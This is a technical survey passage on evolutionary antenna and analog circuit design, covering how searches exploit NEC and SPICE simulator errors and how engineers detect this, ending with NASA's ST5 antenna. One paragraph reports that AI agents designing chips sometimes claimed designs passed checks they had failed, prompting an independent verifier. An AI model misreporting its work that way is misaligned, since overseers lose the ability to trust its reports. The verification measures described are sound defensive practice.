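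The easiest protection is an encoding that cannot represent an invalid model. For the wire discussed earlier, which has a radius of 0.32 millimetres and is modelled at 8.47 gigahertz, NEC-2's segments should be between 2.56 and 3.54 millimetres long. A program can choose the number of segments for each straight piece, but some lengths have no valid division. For example, a 4-millimetre piece is too long for one segment and too short for two. Every length from 7.68 millimetres upward has a valid division, so 7.68 millimetres is a convenient minimum. The 2001 search for an Arecibo feed had no such rule.

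For this wire with the shortest valid segments, each bend must have an angle of at least about 45 degrees. If a program picks the direction of each segment at random in three dimensions, about 15 percent of bends are too sharp. An antenna of seven segments has six bends, so only 39 percent of random shapes meet the limit at every bend. The program can discard the rest before simulating them, or it can store each bend as a number between 45 and 180 degrees, so that every string of digits describes a permitted bend.

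Spacing requires a separate check, because pieces far apart along the wire can come close together in space. With seven pieces, it covers the 15 pairs that do not share a joint. Burke's tests suggest a minimum distance of about two wire diameters, or 1.3 millimetres here, but Cebik's comparisons suggest up to ten. Ten diameters would be 6.4 millimetres, almost a fifth of a wavelength, and a rule that strict would exclude many compact antennas.

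In *Design of Antennas from Primitive Shapes Using Genetic Algorithms*, Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) evolved antennas from up to seven cuboids, cylinders, cones and spheres. To stop metal from bridging the two sides of the feed and causing a short circuit, their program draws a boundary around each shape and forbids overlap between shapes connected to opposite sides. They acknowledge that this also excludes some working antennas, such as loops, in which the two sides connect on purpose.

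### Component values and operating regions

Circuit searches can limit component values in the same way. Shops sell standard parts in only twelve values per tenfold range, so rounding an evolved value to the nearest one can change it by up to 11 percent. Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009), in *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, let the search use any value and rounded afterwards. Filters evolved to withstand damage lost little performance, but circuits evolved to be sensitive to tampering changed noticeably. A search that uses only standard values avoids this risk but cannot adjust a circuit as finely.

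Limits on values do not prevent every overload, so a search should also check the currents SPICE calculates. It can reject a circuit that exceeds a transistor's rated current with almost no extra computation.

Keeping transistors in their intended operating regions takes more work. The patent *Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction* (McConaghy, 2013) describes MOJITO, a program that does most of the operating-region checks before simulating the circuit. A search usually chooses each transistor's width and length, and SPICE then calculates its currents and voltages. MOJITO instead chooses the currents, voltages and lengths, and looks up the widths in a table made from 350,000 points simulated in advance. It can then check with simple arithmetic whether each transistor is in the right region.

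In early runs, the first topology to satisfy all the strict constraints tended to take over the population, and complex amplifiers died out within a few generations because they had more values to get right. McConaghy therefore made each new circuit pass three stages before it competed with the others. The program typically tried 1,000 to 3,000 sets of values to satisfy the arithmetic checks, 100 to 300 more to satisfy operating-region checks in SPICE, and 300 to 1,000 more to reach a minimum performance. The three stages usually took less than ten minutes per circuit.

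### Trusted building blocks

MOJITO's strongest restriction is on topology. It builds operational amplifiers, a standard type of high-gain amplifier, from about 30 blocks that engineers already know. Some blocks are single components, and others are fixed combinations, such as a current mirror, which copies a current to another part of the circuit. Some blocks can be built in any of several known ways, and these choices multiply, so three current mirrors, three loads and two types of input transistor would give 18 combinations. The full library gives 3,528 topologies, compared with 24 and 64 in two earlier systems that also used known circuits.

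Since each transistor belongs to a block with a known purpose, the program also knows which operating region to require, unlike ordinary genetic programming.

McConaghy tested the MOJITO search on a problem with a known answer. With a 1.8-volt supply, an amplifier needs one type of input transistor when its inputs are near 1.5 volts and the opposite type when they are near 0.3 volts. MOJITO returned only designs with the correct type in each case. A later run with five performance goals took about 12 hours on 30 processor cores and returned 1,576 designs. Both tests used a commercial version of SPICE to score the circuits, so they support the search method but do not show how the amplifiers would perform on a chip.

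McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2011), in *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies*, call MOJITO's designs "trustworthy by construction". That trust comes from the topology, but a circuit with a familiar topology can still have absurd component values, as in the diode circuit that drew 41 amperes.

### Finding a cheat, adding a rule and running again

Engineers rarely think of every rule in advance, so they may need many rounds of the cycle that McConaghy and Gielen describe. For the evolved inverter that overloaded its 2N3904 transistor, the first new rule might limit the base current. The next winning design could obey that rule and still draw too much current from the supply, which would require another rule.

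McConaghy calls the missing requirements "holes in goals" and warns that plugging them is tedious and does not guarantee a circuit worth fabricating. MOJITO's first test runs took about five days each on one processor, so ten rounds of plugging holes and rerunning the search would take about seven weeks at that speed. The process also depends on an engineer noticing that something is wrong. An engineer can spot a 0.1-ohm resistor in a circuit diagram, but can't tell from an antenna's shape that its computed gain is 1 dB too high.

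### Scoring under variation

Encoding rules apply to the exact design in the computer, but a workshop builds a slightly different one. A search can allow for this by simulating a candidate x several times with small random changes δ₁, …, δₙ to its dimensions or component values. If f is the score of one simulation, the search can use the mean,

F_mean(x) = [f(x + δ₁) + … + f(x + δₙ)] / n,

or the worst result,

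F_worst(x) = the lowest of f(x + δ₁), …, f(x + δₙ).

Suppose one antenna is sharply tuned and another works over a broad band. If the workshop makes an antenna d percent too large or too small, its gain in decibels is

12 − 12d² for the sharp antenna, and 10 − d²/3 for the broad one.

The sharp antenna loses 3 dB at an error of 0.5 percent, and the broad one at 3 percent. Suppose also that the workshop's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent and the customer requires 9 dB.

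| Measure | Sharp antenna | Broad antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at exact dimensions | 12.0 dB | 10.0 dB |
| Mean gain | 9.0 dB | 9.9 dB |
| Worst gain for errors up to 1 percent | 0.0 dB | 9.7 dB |
| Share of antennas that reach 9 dB | 68% | over 99.9% |

A search that simulates only the exact dimensions picks the sharp antenna, although the broad one is better by every other measure. The last row shows the yield, the share of finished products that meet the specification.

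The measures can also rank the designs differently. In a more careful workshop, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, the sharp antenna has the higher mean gain, 10.9 dB against 10.0 dB, but about one in ten sharp antennas falls below 9 dB. Someone who needs a single antenna, and can measure it and build another if it falls short, might accept that risk, but a manufacturer selling thousands probably would not.

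Kim and colleagues used worst-case scoring to evolve filters that could survive damage. They simulated each filter with a resistor connected across one component, to imitate a partial short circuit, or in series with it, to imitate a partial break. They repeated this for every component and scored the filter by its worst result. A filter from an ordinary search worked well undamaged but stopped filtering properly after a partial short. A filter evolved to withstand such shorts degraded by 6 percent and used about the same number of components. The filter evolved to withstand partial breaks degraded by less than 4 percent, but its response was imperfect even without damage.

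These tests would have required 10 to 18 times as many simulations as an ordinary search. Kim and colleagues reduced this to two or three times as many by abandoning a candidate as soon as it scored below the worst existing parent on any one test. This shortcut suits worst-case scoring because a candidate's score is its lowest test result, which further tests cannot raise.

### Corners, Monte Carlo analysis and yield

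Chip designers' standard method for handling variation in operating conditions is to simulate a circuit at corners, which are combinations of extreme values. Low and high values for temperature, supply voltage and load give 2³ = 8 corners, and the circuit's score is its worst result among them.

Designers often treat manufacturing variation in the same way, by simulating all transistors of a type as unusually fast or unusually slow. McConaghy and Gielen consider this suitable only for digital circuits, because extremes of transistor speed do not produce the extremes of analog performance. For example, in an amplifier with two matched input transistors, any difference between the two causes an unwanted offset in the output. Neighboring transistors on a real chip never match exactly, but these simulations make both equally fast or equally slow, so they show no offset from mismatch.

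Checking every combination of extremes is impossible. An accurate model of manufacturing that McConaghy and Gielen cite has eight random variables per transistor, so a circuit with 30 transistors has 240 variables and 2²⁴⁰ corners. Monte Carlo analysis instead simulates a limited number of random combinations, and the share that meets the specification is an estimate of the yield. If the true yield is Y, the standard error of an estimate from n samples is

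√(Y(1 − Y) / n).

For a true yield of 90 percent, the standard error of the estimate is 9.5 percentage points with ten samples and 3 points with a hundred. A circuit with a true yield of only 74 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing all ten tests. In a search through thousands of candidates, many such circuits will pass by luck, and selection will favor them. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it biases the winner's estimated yield upward. Unlike a fixed simulator error, this bias shrinks with more samples, and an engineer can remove it from the final estimate by testing the winner on new samples.

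Accounting for variation also makes the search much slower. Testing a candidate at eight corners with ten random samples each takes 80 simulations, which is one reason McConaghy and Gielen estimated that a full topology search would take 152 years. *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* presents MOJITO-R, a version of MOJITO that searches at several levels of strictness at once. The easier levels test circuits at fewer manufacturing corners, so their candidates need fewer simulations. One run returned 78,643 designs with different trade-offs between power, area, performance and yield.

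### Adding margin to the target

A margin is the amount by which the target in the search exceeds the specification. If a customer requires a gain of 9 dB and the simulator is never wrong by more than 0.5 dB, a simulated gain of 9.5 dB is enough for a perfectly built antenna, but construction errors need a further allowance. A margin requires no extra simulations, but it may rule out every design or force a compromise, such as a larger antenna.

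The margin should also allow for the effect of selection. In the earlier example of 10,000 random designs, the winner's error averaged 0.9 dB. A margin of 0.5 dB would be too small about four times in five, and covering 95 percent of cases would take about 1.6 dB. If the simulator overrates a few designs by 10 dB, no practical margin is large enough. NASA's engineers used both random perturbation and a margin when they evolved the Space Technology 5 antenna.

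### Adding noise where the simulator is unreliable

When engineers know which parts of a simulation are unreliable, they can randomize those parts so that designs gain nothing from depending on them. Jakobi (1997) developed this method for robots in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. The engineer first chooses a base set, which consists of the interactions between robot and surroundings that are sufficient for the task and that the simulation will model. Everything else the program needs to run is an implementation aspect, which has no counterpart in reality.

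The simulation varies the implementation aspects so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on them cannot score well consistently. It varies the base set only enough to cover the likely modeling errors.

In one test, a small robot drove along a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. Jakobi simulated this with about 300 lines of code and two tables with 152 values in total. The program modeled the walls as an endless corridor, which was wrong at the junction, so Jakobi randomized the robot's wall readings there. Controllers that scored reliably in this crude simulation also worked on the real robot.

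The noise has to change between trials, because a search can exploit noise that is always the same. For example, the light-seeking controller that Jakobi and colleagues had evolved earlier needed the simulator's excess noise to move. With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves. The method also rules out some useful designs, since a controller cannot learn to use a real effect that the simulation leaves out or randomizes.

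Jakobi saw no reason the technique could not work in other areas of engineering. In NEC, the division of a wire into segments is an implementation aspect, because a real wire has no segments. A search that varied the segments between evaluations and kept the lowest gain would have rewarded the false gain in Cebik's misaligned Yagi model much less.

### Errors that survive perturbation

Perturbation exposes fragile designs, and some of these also exploit the simulator. Supergain antennas typically work only over a narrow band, so small errors in size spoil their performance even in a simulation without resistance. Perturbation cannot expose an error that all the neighboring designs share. Averaging the earlier equation S = B + E over the altered copies gives

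mean S = mean B + mean E.

Suppose the simulator overrates a design by 10 dB, and sizes again vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent. If the error occurs only within 0.1 percent of the exact size, it affects about 16 percent of the copies, and the mean error falls to 1.6 dB. If the error extends 5 percent in each direction, it affects practically every copy, and the mean and worst-case scores are both 10 dB too high.

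The diode circuit with the 0.1-ohm resistor has an error of this broad kind. Raising or lowering the resistance by 10 percent changes the current from 41 amperes to 37 or 45, and SPICE still predicts an extremely steady output. If the specification covers only the output, Monte Carlo analysis would put the yield near 100 percent, although every copy would burn out. Scoring under variation can even help such a circuit win, because it lowers the scores of rivals that SPICE simulates correctly but are more sensitive to component values.

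Kim and colleagues found a milder shared error when they built four of their circuits, two of them evolved to withstand damage. At low frequencies, the simulation predicted an output of 1 volt, but all four produced only 0.91 to 0.96 volts. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their test circuit had a 2-volt source and two 1,000-ohm resistors, so an additional 80 to 200 ohms in series would account for it. This resistance may have come from the wire in the inductors. If the simulation omitted it, it was missing from every damaged copy too, so scoring under damage could not have revealed the error.

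### The cost in novelty

Engineers turned to evolution partly because it could find designs nobody would have thought of, and a search limited to familiar parts may lose that advantage. By McConaghy's own comparison, the basic version of MOJITO produces neither new structures nor circuits with new functions. Nygaard and colleagues describe a similar loss in robotics, where methods that favor accurately simulated behavior can draw the search toward simple movements.

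Some researchers therefore keep the search more open. *SPECS* (2026) presents an algorithm that starts from minimal circuits and adds components and connections, and its only constraints keep the wiring valid. But valid wiring guarantees much less than a trusted block does. *AnalogToBi* (2026), which describes a program that generates transistor circuits, notes that such research has mostly aimed at electrically valid circuits, and that making them operate properly remains future work.

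McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs*, propose a compromise in which the search starts from trusted blocks but can also create new structures. It tracks these structures and rewards them only if they improve performance. An engineer can then see which part of a circuit is new and examine it closely. But the search still uses the simulator to measure improvement, so it may reward a new structure because of a simulator error.

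The loss of novelty matters less for wire antennas, because the rules on segments, angles and spacing exclude shapes that NEC-2 cannot evaluate reliably. The angle rule by itself still permits 39 percent of random seven-piece wires, including many that no engineer would draw.

Trusted blocks have a bigger drawback, because they also exclude circuits that SPICE might predict correctly. The restriction is more worthwhile when failure is expensive. A hobbyist can test a strange circuit for the price of a few parts. The masks for a chip can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to McConaghy and Gielen, and an untried topology makes the company more likely to have to pay for them twice.

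## Checking a finished design with physical limits and a second solver

A search needs thousands of simulations, so each one has to be quick. Once the search ends, only a few designs remain, and an engineer can spend hours checking each. It makes sense to start with checks that need only a calculator and leave those that need a different program or a complete chip layout until last.

### Limits on gain and bandwidth

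An antenna's size limits its practical gain. Let a be the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses the antenna, and k be 2π divided by the wavelength. A standard estimate of the highest practical gain, as a plain ratio, is

G = (ka)² + 2ka.

This gives about 16 dB for Pitzer's Yagi, which measured at most about 2 metres in any direction, so the computed 53 dB fails the check. Moderate supergain can exceed the estimate, so a small excess is only a warning. If an antenna is above a metal plane, the sphere must also enclose the antenna's mirror image in the plane.

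Small antennas also have a limited bandwidth. The quality factor Q compares the energy an antenna stores near its wires with the energy it radiates in each cycle. For a small, lossless, linearly polarized antenna, a bound known as the Chu limit is

Q ≥ 1/(ka)³ + 1/(ka).

An antenna with a single resonance keeps its VSWR below 2 over a bandwidth of about 0.71/Q times the center frequency. At 400 megahertz, an antenna that fits in a sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres has a ka of 0.25 and a Q of at least 67, so its bandwidth is at most about 1 percent, or 4 megahertz. If a simulation gives such an antenna a bandwidth of 40 megahertz without losses or a matching circuit, the simulation is wrong. A real antenna can exceed the limit by losing power as heat, which lowers its gain.

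These limits catch only gross errors. An antenna whose true gain is 8 dB can have a computed gain of 9 dB without breaking any of them.

### The average gain test

A lossless antenna must radiate all the power it receives at its feed, so its gain, as a plain ratio averaged evenly over all directions, must be 1. In the average gain test, the engineer places the model in free space, sets every resistance to zero, computes the gain every few degrees over the whole sphere and averages it. Above a perfect ground, all the power goes into the upper hemisphere, so the correct average there is 2, and the engineer divides the result by 2.

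Cebik's *The Average Gain Test* gives one proposed scale for judging the result. The last column shows the gain error for each range.

| Average gain | Meaning | Error in computed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | Pass, probably very accurate | Up to 0.2 dB |
| 0.90 to 0.95, or 1.05 to 1.10 | Usable for most purposes | 0.2 to 0.5 dB |
| 0.80 to 0.90, or 1.10 to 1.20 | Possibly useful, but needs improvement | 0.4 to 1.0 dB |
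| Below 0.80 or above 1.20 | Questionable | More than about 0.8 dB |

The result can also correct the computed gain, since an error in the input power shifts it by the same factor in every direction. If the average gain is A,

corrected gain = computed gain − 10 log₁₀ A,

with both gains in decibels. An average of 1.30 means that NEC has overstated the gain by about 1.1 dB. For a given feed current, input power is proportional to feed resistance, so the corrected resistance is A times the computed one.

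The test exposes the false gain in Cebik's 14-megahertz dipole with an unfed wire nearby. Both wires were 2.5 centimetres thick.

| Distance between wires | Computed gain and resistance | Average gain | Corrected gain and resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 2.2 dBi, 75 ohms | 1.0003 | 2.2 dBi, 75 ohms |
| 10 cm | 2.4 dBi, 74 ohms | 1.0628 | 2.1 dBi, 79 ohms |
| 5 cm | 3.3 dBi, 61 ohms | 1.2942 | 2.2 dBi, 79 ohms |

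The correction assumes that NEC computes the radiation pattern correctly and gets only the input power wrong. This is often a good assumption. In Burke's tests of badly divided feeds, errors in the current hardly affected the total radiated power, and the imbalance came from the feed resistance. But the correction can improve one figure and worsen another. For a folded dipole with wires of unequal thickness, NEC-2 gave a gain of 0.97 dBi and a resistance of less than 400 ohms, with an average gain of 0.75. The correction raises the gain to a plausible 2.2 dBi but lowers the resistance to under 300 ohms, further from the correct value of about 530.

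A bad model can also pass the average gain test. Cebik's example is a square loop with thick horizontal wires and thin vertical ones. Its average gain was 0.99, but NEC-2 calculated a feed resistance of 170 ohms, compared with about 135 in MININEC.

The test also cannot detect missing resistance, because the engineer must remove all resistance before running it. A simulated supergain antenna with lossless wires radiates all the power it receives, so it can pass perfectly.

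### Changing the number of segments

To test convergence, an engineer divides the wires into more and more segments until the results stop changing appreciably. According to Cebik, a simple dipole may need only 10 to 15 segments per wavelength, while other antennas need many times more and some never converge. The test revealed problems in two models that the average gain test had missed. A triangular antenna fed at one corner had an average gain of 0.96 even with few segments, but its results converged only with many. An X-shaped antenna with thick and thin wires also had an average gain of 0.96, but its results did not converge at any number of segments Cebik tried.

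The engineer should record the feed resistance and reactance as well as the gain, since the gain can settle while the impedance keeps drifting. This drift can occur even when the model is good. Burke points out that shorter segments also narrow the simulated gap at the feed, which increases its capacitance. The impedance can therefore keep changing after the current on the rest of the antenna has settled.

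Thick wires limit how far an engineer can test a result by adding segments. For the 0.32-millimetre-radius wire at 8.47 gigahertz, NEC-2's segments should be between 2.56 and 3.54 millimetres long, so the engineer can raise their number by at most 38 percent. Beyond that, the short segments themselves may change the result. Agreement between runs with different numbers of segments is also weak evidence where wires of different thickness meet, because NEC-2 converges to a wrong answer there.

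### Putting the real surroundings back

The average gain and convergence tests check whether the code has solved the given problem correctly. Burke calls errors in that solution numerical modeling errors and distinguishes them from physical modeling errors, which arise when the model leaves out part of the real antenna or its surroundings. He writes that the importance of physical errors usually has to be judged from experience, and that in experiments they are often larger than the numerical errors.

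Wire resistance is the easiest omission to fix. If the wires add half an ohm at the feed, an antenna with a radiation resistance of 50 ohms loses only 0.04 dB. An antenna with a radiation resistance of half an ohm, as a supergain antenna might have, would lose half its power, or 3 dB. Rerunning the simulation once with the resistance of copper is enough to tell these cases apart.

Next, the engineer can replace an infinite ground plane with the actual metal sheet and add supports, cables or nearby equipment. Making one change at a time is best, because two errors can cancel. Linden's simulation of a finite sheet was too slow for a search but practical for one antenna. The gain in accuracy may be small. Burke compared NEC-5 with published measurements of a 6-centimetre wire on a metal cube. The cube stood on a 78-centimetre square sheet and the simulation used an infinite plane, but the results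 differed only by a slight shift in frequency.

### Why a second solver may share the first one's errors

Suppose two solvers give the same antenna the scores

S₁ = B + C + U₁ and S₂ = B + C + U₂.

The two solvers score a design as B + C + U₁ and B + C + U₂, where B is the true performance, C is an error that both solvers share, and U₁ and U₂ are errors specific to each. The scores differ by U₁ − U₂, so comparing them cannot reveal C. A search with the first solver favours designs with a large C + U₁. Running the winner in the second solver removes the inflated U₁ from the score but leaves the inflated C.

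NEC-2 and NEC-4 both use the thin-wire approximation, the same formula for the current and a single match point per segment. They differ mainly in where they place the current filament. Disagreement between them is a useful warning, but because they can share errors, agreement is much weaker evidence that the simulated result is correct.

In *Parallel Sources, Angular Junctions, and Average Gain*, Cebik connected two dipoles to one feed and reduced the angle between them. At 90 degrees, the gains from NEC-2 and NEC-4 differed by 0.07 dB. At about 20 degrees, NEC-2 gave 2.96 dBi and NEC-4 gave 2.32 dBi, which exposed NEC-2's greater sensitivity to the sharp angles that evolved wire antennas often have. Both values exceeded the possible gain of a dipole, and correcting them with the average gain test reduced both to 2.03 dBi.

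In a two-band loop antenna, Cebik removed the sharp angles by giving each loop its own feed wire, 15 millimetres from the other. At 28 megahertz, NEC-2 then gave a gain of 6.29 dBi and NEC-4 gave 6.30 dBi, but both codes had an average gain of 0.915. When he moved the feed wires 76 millimetres apart, both gains rose to 6.69 dBi and both averages became 1.000, so both codes' earlier gains had been about 0.4 dB too low.

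Two codes can agree on a wrong gain even after correction. For a similar antenna at 28.5 megahertz, NEC-2 gave 11.31 dBi and NEC-4 gave 10.43 dBi, and correction brought both to 9.65 dBi. With separate feed wires, both codes gave 12.04 dBi, with averages of 1.001. The sharp junction had evidently also distorted the currents and the radiation pattern, which the correction cannot fix.

NEC-4 and NEC-5 make a better pair. Burke calls their numerical methods mostly independent and considers a result very likely correct for the idealized model if both programs agree on it. But both assume that current is spread evenly around each wire, so their agreement is weak evidence for wires less than about two diameters apart. Checking an antenna with wires that close requires a model of the wires' surfaces.

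Finite-element and finite-difference programs are even more independent. They divide the space around the antenna into small cells and compute the field in each. However, they need very small cells near a thin wire, and some programs save time by using their own thin-wire approximation. If the engineer specifies the same lossless metal and infinite ground, the results will also contain the errors those assumptions cause.

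### The TDRS-C antenna

NASA's planned TDRS-C communications satellite was to carry 46 identical antennas that work together as one steerable antenna. *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element* describes how Globus, Linden and Lohn evolved the individual antenna. It had to have a gain above 15 dBic straight ahead, above 10 dBic up to 20 degrees to the side and below 5 dBic beyond 30 degrees. It also had to cover two bands between 2,030 and 2,300 megahertz.

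The researchers used a Yagi with crossed rods and let the search choose the rods' sizes and spacing. They scored every candidate in NEC4 above an infinite ground plane, which they found accurate enough. They began with about 150 evolutionary runs of up to 50,000 evaluations each. A simpler search then improved the best design from each run by repeatedly making random changes to it, and the best 23 of those designs went through another round. The limits on the three stages add up to nearly 25 million evaluations.

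The fitness function's targets were 15.25 and 10.25 dBic, which included a margin of 0.25 dB because "simulation is never completely accurate". That margin is small after such a long search. Even the strictest band of the average gain test permits an error of about 0.2 dB.

One of the 23 antennas exceeded the specification in NEC4. It had 15 crossed elements, stood 47 centimetres high and used wire 3.2 millimetres thick. By the size estimate given earlier, a 47-centimetre antenna can practically reach a gain of about 21 dB, even without counting its image in the ground plane, so 15 dBic was plausible. The thick wire made the numerical model harder to check, because segments should be at most 13 millimetres long at 2,300 megahertz, but the accuracy of a thin-wire kernel declines when they are shorter than about five radii, or 8 millimetres.

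The team then analysed the antenna with WIPL-D, a commercial moment-method program for wires, metal plates and insulators, which they considered more accurate. A further evolutionary search using WIPL-D made minor adjustments that improved the design. This weakened WIPL-D as a check, because adjusting an antenna to score well in a solver also selects for that solver's errors. Globus and colleagues do not report how far the two programs' results differed, or whether WIPL-D modelled the wires as thin filaments or as surfaces.

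The chamber test of the finished antenna was therefore the independent check. Globus and colleagues plot the simulated and measured gain and reflection, but they give no figures for the difference and describe the results only as "largely consistent" with simulation. Linden, Hornby and colleagues use the same words in a longer account. The test broadly supports the design but does not establish its reality gap in decibels. It also used a single antenna, while in the array 45 others would surround it.

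### Running a circuit again with other settings

For a circuit, the easiest check is to repeat the SPICE simulation with stricter settings, such as half the time step and a relative tolerance of 0.001 percent instead of 0.1 percent. With the simplest method, the discharging capacitor described earlier keeps 38.6 percent of its voltage with ten steps and 37.7 percent with twenty. This method's error is roughly proportional to the step, so the remaining error is about as large as the change, 0.9 percentage points. Subtracting that from 37.7 gives 36.8 percent, the exact answer.

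SPICE adds a small conductance, gmin, to help the simulation converge. An engineer can change gmin to test whether a result depends on it. Raising it tenfold reduces the false gain of 10⁹ in Kundert and Clifford's idealized inverter to 10⁸, but hardly changes a gain that comes from the transistors.

Running the solver from different starting voltages can reveal a second solution. Some voltage references have two stable states, one of which supplies no useful output. SPICE may find the working state while the real circuit powers up in the other, so the engineer should also simulate the supply rising from zero.

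Switching to another simulator tests the numerical method more thoroughly but does little to test the transistor model, since both programs usually put the same parameters from the chip manufacturer into the same equations. Two antenna codes that share a kernel have a similar limitation. To test the transistor model, the engineer needs a more complete model, such as the manufacturer's model that Stoica and colleagues used for their logic gate, or measurements of single transistors at similar currents.

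The program that turns waveforms into a score is also worth checking. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had AI agents take several circuits from a specification to a finished layout. Because the agents sometimes reported that a design had passed a check when it hadn't, a separate verifier repeated the layout checks and recalculated the main results from the simulator's raw waveforms. A similar recalculation would expose an error like the misplaced result markers that could have affected Pitzer's search.

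### Inspecting currents and operating regions

SPICE has already calculated every voltage and current, so listing them takes almost no extra work. The engineer compares each component's peak current, voltage and heat with the limits in its data sheet. This check catches the diode that carries 41 amperes, even if the circuit's output looks correct.

The next check is each transistor's operating region. A MOSFET that has to supply a steady current or amplify normally works in saturation, where its current depends only weakly on the voltage across it. With too little voltage, it behaves more like a resistor. In *OPERA* (Saxena and Mandal, 2026), a standard optimizer sized six amplifiers, with candidates tested at 15 corners. In every run it found designs that met the specification, but some transistors were as much as 169 millivolts short of saturation. When the shortfall was limited, usually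 to 50 millivolts, the optimizer succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs on the five larger circuits.

Such a shortfall shows the engineer where the result depends on the model being accurate outside the usual region. It does not prove that the design will fail. Five of the amplifiers that Saxena and Mandal's own AI agent designed also had a transistor 23 to 63 millivolts short at one corner, yet they met every target in simulation. *AnalogScout* (2026) describes a system that automates this inspection. An evaluator that the AI agent cannot modify checks saturation and the specification under typical conditions, and circuits that pass go on to be checked at nine corners.

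### Simulating the layout

The simulation that includes the wiring takes the most computation. The engineer or a program first draws the layout, then checks that the factory can make its shapes and that its connections match the netlist. An extraction program calculates the resistance and stray capacitance of the wires, and SPICE simulates the circuit with these added. *From Layout to Physics* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of 172 layouts, this simulation took about 30 times as long as the extraction.

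In *AutoCkt*, Settaluri, Haj-Ali and colleagues (2020) compared simulation times for an amplifier whose topology an expert had chosen. Simulating the plain circuit took 2.4 seconds, while drawing, extracting and simulating the layout took 91 seconds. They therefore trained a neural network to choose component values using only the fast simulation, then let it continue with the slow one. With the slow simulation, it needed an average of 23 simulations instead of 10, but met all 40 targets. They also compared results before and after extraction for 50 designs. They show the percentage differences in a histogram and describe them as potentially large.

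Recent results range from minor losses to outright failure. When Saxena and Mandal extracted their six amplifiers, the unity-gain frequency, above which an amplifier no longer amplifies, fell by 2 to 7 percent. The phase margin, which measures how far an amplifier with feedback is from oscillating, fell by 1 to 8 degrees. This put three of the six first layouts below the required 60 degrees, the worst at 53.3, and the agent had to adjust them. In *PANDA* (2026), one amplifier's unity-gain frequency fell much further, from 10.84 to 4.19 megahertz, although its gain remained high at 76.1 dB.

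To find the cause of such a loss, *CASCoDe* (2026) compares simulations with no parasitics, with capacitance only, and with capacitance and resistance. Its agent can also reduce the resistance of one connection in the simulation and measure how much performance recovers. The final check uses the unmodified layout.

These circuits all have conventional topologies, so they do not show how much an evolved circuit would lose. Extraction also does not change the transistor equations, and it may not cover every component. Saxena and Mandal, for example, kept some resistors and capacitors ideal in their extracted simulations.

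### Choosing the next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or bandwidth is too high for the antenna's size | Wrong input power, missing resistance or a misread result | Read the simulator's output by hand, then run the average gain test |
| Average gain is outside 0.95 to 1.05 | Uneven segments at the feed, close wires or a sharp bend | Even out and align the segments, then model the surfaces |
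| Average gain is near 1, but the impedance keeps drifting | Wires of different thickness, or a narrowing feed gap | Use NEC-5 or a surface model |
| Gain collapses when the wires have resistance | Supergain | Include the resistance and repeat the search |
| NEC-2 and NEC-4 agree on an antenna with very close wires | Possible error in the shared thin-wire approximation | Use a surface model |
| Two independent solvers disagree | An error in either one | Try both on a similar antenna with a known answer |
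| A circuit's result changes with the tolerance, time step or gmin | Numerical error or an artificial conductance | Tighten the settings and check that the currents balance |
| A circuit meets its targets with an overloaded or unsaturated transistor | A missing constraint, or a model outside its range | Add the constraint and repeat the search |
| A circuit fails only after extraction | Stray capacitance or wire resistance | Extract the capacitance alone, then vary one connection at a time |

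## Building and measuring: the antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission sent three small satellites into orbit to test new spacecraft technology and measure how solar activity affects Earth's magnetosphere, the region of space where Earth's magnetic field dominates. Each satellite was about half a metre across, weighed about 25 kilograms with fuel and carried two antennas, one on the top and one on the bottom. A team from NASA and Linden's company evolved antennas for the mission, built them and measured them in a chamber. Because the team published its requirements and fitness function, readers can follow the design from specification to hardware.

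### The requirements

The original plan put the satellites in an elongated orbit about 35,000 kilometres above Earth, where they would communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz |
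| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| VSWR | Below 1.2 when transmitting, below 1.5 when receiving |
| Gain | At least 0 dBic from 40 to 80 degrees, all the way around |
| Diameter and height | Below 15.24 cm each |
| Mass | Below 165 g |

The angles start from the antenna's vertical axis, so 0 degrees is straight up and 90 degrees is level with the top of the satellite.

The ring from 40 to 80 degrees covers 30 percent of all directions, so a gain of 0 dBic throughout it required sending at least 30 percent of the power there. That is physically easy, but spreading the power evenly, with circular polarization, at two frequencies 16 percent apart was difficult. The VSWR limits were also strict, since a VSWR of 1.2 means that less than 1 percent of the power reflects back, and 1.5 means that 4 percent does.

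The mission managers also specified a "desired" pattern with more gain near the horizontal, because of how the satellites would be oriented toward Earth. The desired gain was 0 dBic at 40 degrees, 2 dBic at 80 degrees and 4 dBic at 90 degrees. The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University held the contract for the mission's antennas. Its engineers designed a quadrifilar helix, the same four-wire spiral type as the Mars Odyssey antenna, to suit the desired pattern. The evolutionary team worked independently at the same time.

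### Two ways to describe an arm

The team decided in advance, based on experience with wire antennas, that the antenna would have four identical arms on one feed wire, each turned 90 degrees from the next. The search only had to design one arm, which the software rotated to make the other three. Two algorithms designed the arm in different ways.

In the first, each candidate was a small program similar to those that steer the drawing "turtle" in the programming language LOGO. Construction starts at the top of a vertical feed wire 4 millimetres long. The command forward(length, radius) adds a straight wire and moves to its end, and three rotation commands turn the direction of travel about the x, y or z axis. For example, a 30-degree rotation followed by forward(1.0, 0.032) adds a wire 1 centimetre long with a radius of 0.32 millimetres, and copying this wire produces a cross of four wires.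 The arm branches wherever the program does. Each arm had to stay within its own quarter of the horizontal plane.

The winning program was much longer than the antenna's shape required, with sequences of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough. The extra rotations did no harm, because NEC receives only the finished list of wires.

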